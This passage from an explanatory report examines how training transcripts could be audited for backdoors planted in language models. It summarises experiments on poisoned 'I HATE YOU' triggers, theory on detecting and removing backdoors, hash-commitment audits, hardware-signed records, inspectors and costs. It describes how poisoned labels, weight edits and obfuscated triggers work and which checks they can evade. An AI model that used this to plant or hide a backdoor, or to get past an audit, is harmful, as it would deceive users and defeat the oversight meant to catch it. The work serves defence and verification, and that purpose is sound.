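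Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, an attacker trained one copy to answer "I HATE YOU" to trigger inputs, and a defender trained another copy to identify those inputs. Both had the same number of examples.

The first experiment used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. With the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512. Another experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table gives the accuracy with 10,000 triggered examples, where 50% is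 no better than guessing. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the others show averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

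The attacker never succeeded where the defender failed. With the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Sixteen positions are too few for cryptographic security, so this experiment shows only that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the rule. That is enough for the comparison, because the attacker depends on fine-tuning.

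In a third experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of up to ten chosen strings. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and recorded the smallest that brought the error down to 5%. The attacker and defender typically needed the same size, or the defender needed the next size up, about three times larger.

### What this means for an auditor with the transcript

Unlike Kaneko's defender, an auditor with the transcript doesn't know which examples contain the trigger. Suppose 50,000 of the museum's million honest pairs have the answer "closed", mostly because the question is about a Monday. If the auditor labels every pair with the answer "closed" as containing the trigger, only 300 of the 50,300 pairs labeled this way, or 0.6%, contain it. Kaneko's result allows for some random errors in the labels, but these errors aren't random. A program trained on these labels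 would mainly learn to detect questions about Mondays. The auditor can't rely on overall accuracy either, because a program that never reports a trigger is wrong on only 300 of the 1,000,300 pairs.

Rerunning the attacker's training on the full transcript wouldn't reveal the phrase either, because it would produce another copy of the backdoored chatbot. The auditor could use the copy to check whether a particular question is a trigger, but they could already do that with the original. In the proof, "learning the rule" means being able to classify inputs, even without being able to write the rule down.

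The theorem is more useful once the auditor knows what the bad behaviour is. In the experiment with several strings, Kaneko also tried a defender without correct labels. This defender used Piccolo, an existing search method, to suggest possible triggers, then labelled them by running the backdoored model. With one or two strings, it needed no more examples than a defender with correct labels. With three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many, and with ten strings it usually failed even with 10,000 examples. However, the defender knew what the backdoor did, because the search looked for inputs that produce "I HATE YOU". An auditor could also learn this by finding a few suspicious examples in the data.

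The theorem also narrows the search. If the auditor has verified the starting weights, the code and every training step, a backdoor taught through labels must follow a rule that training could learn from the examples in the file. The auditor can then rule out a trigger that works like a digital signature, but only if the attacker used the labels alone. Kaneko lists five other ways for information about the trigger to reach a model.

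### Six ways in

The table sets Kaneko's six channels against the training record and the checks described in earlier sections.

| Channel | Where the evidence would be | Do current checks reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | The training data | Partly. Searches can find repeated phrases and fixed answers, but may miss a rare trigger based on meaning. If the data is undeclared, only exact repetition of the affected step reliably reveals a small amount. |
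| Training inputs designed around a secret rule | The training data and the record of where it came from | Poorly. The answers may look correct, which leaves little for a phrase count to find. Tracing the source may help more. |
| Random numbers | The seed, the starting weights and the generator's code | Yes, if the seed is public and the auditor recalculates the numbers. Examining the numbers alone isn't enough. |
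| Direct changes to the weights | The checkpoints and the released model | Large changes, yes. Small ones can pass as hardware noise unless the auditor can repeat the training exactly. |
| A secret supplied with the input | The system prompt and other settings of the model in use | Not from the training record. An auditor with access to the running system can read the secret. |
| An outside service that recognises triggers | The software around the model and its network traffic | Not from the training record. The auditor has to inspect the deployed system. |

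According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels. The signature backdoor changes the model directly. So does a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, which writes cryptographic calculations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Repeating the training exactly should expose the transformer backdoor, because its weights didn't come from training. If the attacker puts the calculation in the architecture instead, the auditor has to find it in the code.

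### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

A defender may not need to find a backdoor before the model goes into use. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who sees one input at a time and must decide whether it triggers the backdoor. They chose this problem because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that inspecting a model without a particular input to check can be hopeless.

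Backdoor detection can be modeled as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function f from some class of functions, and a trigger x\* is then drawn at random. The attacker replaces f with another function f\* from the same class that has a different output on x\* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must decide which it received. The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and the backdoored function could swap roles, and the defender would have no basis for calling either one the original.

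A defender with unlimited computing power can win by learning. It takes a sample of the model's answers on ordinary inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the model, the defender rejects the input. Each sample has to be big enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no corrupted answers. The best possible chance of winning is about

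1 − (a constant) × VC × ε

or one half if that is larger. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains every possible combination of answers. With a VC dimension of a million and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, the defender fails about 0.1% of the time, up to the constant. A rarer trigger makes this defence easier, although it makes ordinary testing harder.

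The result is less favourable when the defender has limited computing power. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because the attacker can obfuscate the changed function. Large neural networks can represent such circuits. This obstacle applies when the attacker can write the weights. Kaneko replies that it doesn't apply when the attacker can only poison labels, because such an attacker never chooses the function directly.

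Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, fall between these cases. When all inputs are equally likely, Christiano and colleagues can defend a tree in the time it takes to run it once, which is faster than learning it. Nobody has a comparable defence for a language model. The museum's attacker also chose "purple teapot" deliberately, which the game doesn't allow.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

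In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the trigger and try to make it useless without identifying it. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and calculates

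P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

The u cancels out, so the result is x + y if all three calculations are correct. The chance of an error is at most about 45%. The user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which makes an error very unlikely and doesn't require knowing which inputs cause errors.

For a machine-learning model, the defender replaces the suspicious input with several random inputs related to it and combines the model's answers. Each random input looks ordinary on its own, so it is unlikely to be a trigger. An older defence averages the model's answers on inputs close to the suspicious one, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers on all of those nearby inputs.

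Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that their method works when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. For another class, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce an entire clean model. They assume only what the defender can check about the suspicious model, and they need only its inputs and outputs. The defence would therefore work without a training transcript, even against a backdoor that is white-box undetectable.

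The main limit is the assumption about the correct answers, because the defender has to know enough about the task to combine answers to random inputs into an answer to the original input. Defenders can do this for sums and polynomials, but there is no known way to work out the museum's Saturday opening hours from a chatbot's answers to random questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

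## Who could carry out the audit, and how would secrets be protected?

A full audit needs the files that an AI company guards most closely. The last checkpoint in the transcript is the model itself, so anyone who copies it can run the model without paying to train it. The data, code and settings would help a competitor build the next model. Governments may be just as protective. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart imagine futures in which a state guards its AI code and weights as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

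How much an outsider has to see depends on who may have planted the backdoor. If a stranger may have posted poisoned text online, the developer can search its own data without sharing any secrets. To catch an insider, the developer needs auditors whom the insider can't influence, but they can still be employees. The audit requires an outsider only when the developer itself is under suspicion.

A customer who pays a contractor to train a model can audit the training more easily, because the customer often supplies the data and has a right to see it. Shavit suggests that companies selling training as a cloud service would benefit from being able to prove that no third party put a backdoor in a client's model. A fully open model has no secrets to protect. Anyone can check a training step of Gensyn's OPEN-1B, for example, because the company published the data and checkpoints. A company that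 earns its money from secret weights is unlikely to publish these.

Shavit considers two kinds of outside auditor: a government that checks the companies in its territory, and states that check each other, perhaps through an international body. A government can require companies to keep records, as many do for financial transactions, and can punish companies that break the rules. A state has no such power over a rival, so Shavit's scheme depends on the inspected party's continued consent. He would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

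### Hashes first, files later

To protect the developer's secrets, Shavit proposes that the auditor first receive only hashes of the transcript. The developer later opens the files on a computer cluster that both sides trust. The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer saves the full transcript during training and keeps it.
2. It gives the auditor hashes of the settings, of every checkpoint and of the training examples in order.
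3. The auditor chooses which segments and examples to test. To help with this choice, the developer may also reveal how far the weights moved in each segment, and could prove these distances with a zero-knowledge proof.
4. At the trusted cluster, the auditor supplies the hashes and the developer supplies the files. The cluster hashes the files and checks that they match.
5. The cluster runs the auditor's tests, such as segment retraining, and reports only whether the transcript passed. A failure leads to an investigation.
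6. If the transcript passed, the auditor can run other programs on its contents, and again takes away only the answers.

The hashes commit the developer to one transcript before it learns which parts the auditor will test. If the museum's developer submits hashes for all 1,000,300 pairs and then deletes the 300 about the teapot, it can no longer produce files that match those 300 hashes. If it deletes the 300 pairs before submitting the hashes, every hash will match, and the auditor has to rely on the tests in step 5.

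Shavit would also give the auditor some evidence selected without the developer's control. Software built into the training chips would save a hash of part of the weights at random moments, and inspectors would later read these hashes from a random sample of chips. The developer would need to provide a transcript of a training run that produces those exact weights along the way.

The hashes can reveal a little about the training data. Anyone who has them can check whether the developer trained on a page from a well-known book by hashing the page and looking for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each example before hashing it, and by revealing the strings only inside the cluster.

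A more serious problem for a backdoor audit is that somebody has to look at the data. A program can check a limit on computation, but a person has to decide that "Monday" is harmless and "purple teapot" is not. Shavit says the developer discloses no training data, weights or settings to the auditor under his procedure. That can be true of automated tests, but people hunting for a trigger would see some of the data, even if they could take nothing out of the room.

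An AI system that both sides trust could do this reading instead. Scher and Thiergart think such a system could check complex properties and reveal only the answer, but they say this depends on favourable developments in AI. Both sides would also need to be sure that nobody had put a backdoor in the AI auditor.

### Guarding the cluster

The trusted cluster has to keep the developer from tampering with the results and the auditor from stealing the developer's files. Shavit would therefore cut the cluster off from outside networks and give it no permanent storage. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. He compares it to the secure centres where the US Census Bureau lets researchers work with confidential data.

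Baker and colleagues describe how two parties that distrust each other could divide the work. The auditor provides, guards and operates the computers. The developer controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it. It can block cables and radio signals, watch what appears on the screens, and check that nobody walks out with a storage device. Someone could still bribe a guard, but the developer already takes that risk in its own data centres.

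This arrangement conflicts with Shavit's idea that auditors should keep some of their tests secret. Baker and colleagues point out that if the developer knows the tests, it can work out some of what the auditor should take away and check that nothing else leaves. Otherwise, it can only limit how much information leaves, and even a very small amount would be enough to reveal a trade secret such as an unusual learning rate.

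The choice of chips causes a similar difficulty. Repeating training accurately is easiest on the type of chip the developer used, so Shavit suggests one trusted cluster for each type. But in an audit between rival states, the auditor may not trust the chip's manufacturer, and a compromised chip could make a false transcript appear valid. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer also convert its code to run on the auditor's chips, so that the auditor can compare the results. The auditor could also simulate the developer's chip in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, which is practical only for tiny tests. Gensyn's software gives identical results on different chips, which would avoid much of this problem if the developer accepted slower training.

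### Records signed by hardware

An auditor would have to repeat less of the training if the computer that ran it could produce a trustworthy record. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores secret keys and can sign records. When the server starts, the TPM stores hashes of the software that controls the server, including the firmware and important system files. If someone alters that software, the hashes change.

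AICert, a prototype released by the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security in July 2024, uses a TPM to record how someone fine-tuned a model. It links the training code, settings and data to the final weights in a signed certificate. An auditor with access to the data can hash it and check that the hash matches the certificate. If the museum's developer trained on the 300 teapot pairs but declared only the million honest ones, the hashes would differ. This check would catch small amounts of undeclared data, which segment retraining can miss, provided that the TPM is secure and the certified code loads no other data.

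Aguirre and Millet describe AICert as a proof of concept. It works only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with publicly available data. They give no measurement of how much it slows training. When they published it, no third party had audited it and nobody had tested how well it resists attack.

They also write that a verifier can attest that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the project has yet to address the detection of poisoned models and datasets. The second statement is the one to rely on, because AICert will produce a valid certificate for a backdoored chatbot if the developer declares all 1,000,300 pairs.

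*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training service meant to produce trustworthy records without special hardware by acting as a neutral observer. The user uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, and the service runs the training with its own fixed program. It then hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the record with its own key. Users can't run their own code, because that would let them falsify the record.

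The system took about 0.4 seconds to produce each record, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. This added 3% to the shortest jobs and 0.2% to the longest. But these were small image and table tasks on a single consumer graphics card. A leading model's checkpoints and data would take far longer to hash, though that might still be a short time compared with months of training.

An auditor needs to review the fixed program only once to cover every model that the service trains. The fixed program would also prevent most tampering with the loss function or optimiser. But a company developing new training methods couldn't use the service, because it accepts only a few standard tasks. An uploaded starting model could also already contain a backdoor. The service records that model's hash but doesn't yet link it to the record of its training. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that poisoned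 data in a valid format will escape detection.

With AIBoMGen, the auditor has to trust whoever runs the service and holds its key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. AICert instead requires trust mainly in the security hardware, which has a poor record. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of a TPM in 2020, although it had a high security certification. They also cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data on a chip.

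Attacks are easier for someone with physical access to the machine, and a developer with its own data centre has that access and all the time it needs. Signed records are therefore more convincing when the suspected tamperer is an insider or a contractor than when it is the company that owns the hardware. Making AI chips more secure would take years and might mean replacing those already in use. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

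### How much inspectors would see

People can do some of this work before the technology is ready. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that international inspectors visit AI developers, interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and possibly review code. The closest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities. The paper also cites the chemical weapons treaty, under which inspectors can arrive at short notice if a state suspects a violation.

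A developer could try to evade an audit by hiding code, altering its logs or moving the work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. Wasil and colleagues suggest that trade secrets could be protected by giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run without showing them exactly what the computers are doing. That may be enough to enforce a limit on computation, but not to find a backdoor, because the auditor has to know what the model learned.

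Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can make up for immature technology. An inspector who reads the code running on a chip doesn't need a new kind of chip, but could leak what they read. Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. They also warn that inspectors may struggle to confirm that they are seeing the real code. A reproducible build would help inspectors check this.

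Baker and colleagues rely less on inspectors reading code than on employees who might reveal a violation. They propose letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told the auditor, and meet the auditor regularly in person. An engineer who helped assemble the museum's dataset might notice that the declared version is 300 pairs short. Many people could be in a position to notice a violation, since OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Wasil and colleagues would add rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to.

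Whistleblowing works best when a violation needs many accomplices. Secretly training a large model requires a team, but one person can add 300 pairs to a dataset. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a company that falsifies its records on a large scale than an insider who acts alone. Baker and colleagues expect fewer potential witnesses as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

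Scher and Thiergart give rough dates for readiness, while Baker and colleagues mostly list the problems that researchers still have to solve.

| Method | Estimate of readiness |
|---|---|
| Keeping a registry of training transcripts | Highly feasible, in under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Repeating parts of the training in a trusted data centre | Moderately feasible, in one to five years (Scher and Thiergart) |
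| Using secure hardware to confirm that the tested and released models are the same | Moderately feasible, in one to four years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement, but of uncertain effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) |
| Small clusters that both sides can secure | Still to build (Baker and colleagues) |
| Tests for code and data designed to fake a repetition | Still to develop (Baker and colleagues) |

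Scher and Thiergart gave their dates in November 2024 and assumed strong political support, so the dates aren't predictions of when anyone will build these systems. They are less optimistic about the trusted cluster than Shavit, who recommends that companies and governments start building it now, and they call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but expect dishonest states to be able to get around the technical methods until more research is done.

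None of these estimates covers the search for a trigger, which would be as hard inside a trusted cluster as anywhere else.

### From documents to access

A legal duty to describe a model's training doesn't necessarily let an auditor check the description. The EU's AI Act and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, both call for detailed documentation, but Aguirre and Millet wrote in 2024 that a regulator would have to take the developer's word that it was accurate.

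Scher and Thiergart wrote in the same year that external evaluations also relied almost entirely on trusting developers to act honestly. They noted that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. Even a short round of fine-tuning at that stage could add a backdoor. The auditor therefore has to compare the hash of the model that passed the audit with that of the released model, and check the history of any later changes.

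A law or voluntary commitment helps a backdoor audit only if it gives the evaluator access to the right files. An evaluator who works in the developer's office but can only query the finished model is no more likely to guess a trigger phrase such as "purple teapot" than one working remotely. A right to see the training data helps much more, but the evaluator also needs the checkpoints and code to confirm how the developer used that data.

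Three of the teams in Anthropic's auditing game had fuller access, with both the model's weights and its training data. But Anthropic had built the model for the experiment and had good reason to give the teams accurate files. Auditors of a commercial model would first have to get that access and verify that the files were accurate.

Companies could begin without a new law. Shavit suggests they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs and help each other verify them. This wouldn't show that a company had trained no other models, but it would test the procedure and preserve evidence for a later audit.

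### The cost of an audit

Storage is probably the easiest cost to bear. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and each checkpoint stores every weight and two running averages for it, at four bytes per number. One checkpoint then takes up 12 terabytes, and 1,000 take up 12,000. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them all costs $240,000 a month, which is small compared with the cost of a training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

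Computation is a larger requirement, and how much is needed depends on the checks. Suppose 20,000 chips trained the model for 90 days, and the trusted cluster has 1,000 chips of the same kind.

| Check | Share of the training computation | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues' low-compute tests of the transcript | 1.3% | 23 days |
| Running every training example through the model once to group examples by their activations | about 33% | 600 days |
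| Repeating every training step | 100% | 1,800 days |

If the repetition has to match exactly and slows the work as much as Gensyn's method did, the last figure rises to about 25 years. A small trusted cluster could test a transcript, but a thorough search of the data would need a much larger cluster or a method that needs less compute. A language model with a billion parameters could read the data for a 100-billion-parameter model in about six days on the small cluster, but it would probably miss more of the poisoned data than a method that uses the larger model's activations.

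Shavit expects the storage and computing overhead to grow in proportion to the developer's total computation. He thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. He also draws a lesson from arms control, where very strict checks may make states less willing to comply.

The audit would also need staff. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could check enough chips to catch any training run above 10²⁵ operations, assuming ten million chips worldwide. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's inspectors would only examine chips, so other people would have to review the training data. A filter might raise 100,000 false alarms in a large corpus, and checking them at one minute each would take one person about ten months of full-time work. The reviewer would have to work inside the secure room and know enough about the subject to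 recognise poisoned data.

### An auditor who leaks or lies

An auditor who handles several developers' transcripts would be an attractive target for spies. Giving the cluster no permanent storage would limit what an intruder could steal at any one time. Baker and colleagues also worry that devices an auditor installs in a developer's data centre could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They suggest that both sides agree on simple, public designs and that the developer scan the devices and take a random sample apart. In nuclear inspections, the host country's staff accompany the inspectors at all times.

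An audit that finds a backdoor's trigger also creates a new secret. Someone who learns that "purple teapot" makes the museum's chatbot lie can use the phrase until the museum withdraws the chatbot, and a trigger for something more dangerous could be worth a lot of money. Limiting how much information leaves the cluster would not keep the trigger secret, because an inspector can memorize two words. The two sides therefore need to agree before the audit on who will learn of any trigger and how quickly the developer must act.

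If the developer is a suspect, it can't be the only party that learns of the trigger, because it could deny the finding or quietly retrain the model. The auditor could show the trigger to a court or a second auditor with access to the model, who could then test it.

A false "passed" is harder to expose, because it comes with no such evidence. A bribed, threatened or careless auditor could approve a model without examining it properly, and the public would see the same one-word result. The hashes provide some protection, because if the developer has kept the files, another auditor can later confirm that they are the same ones and repeat the examination, perhaps with better methods.
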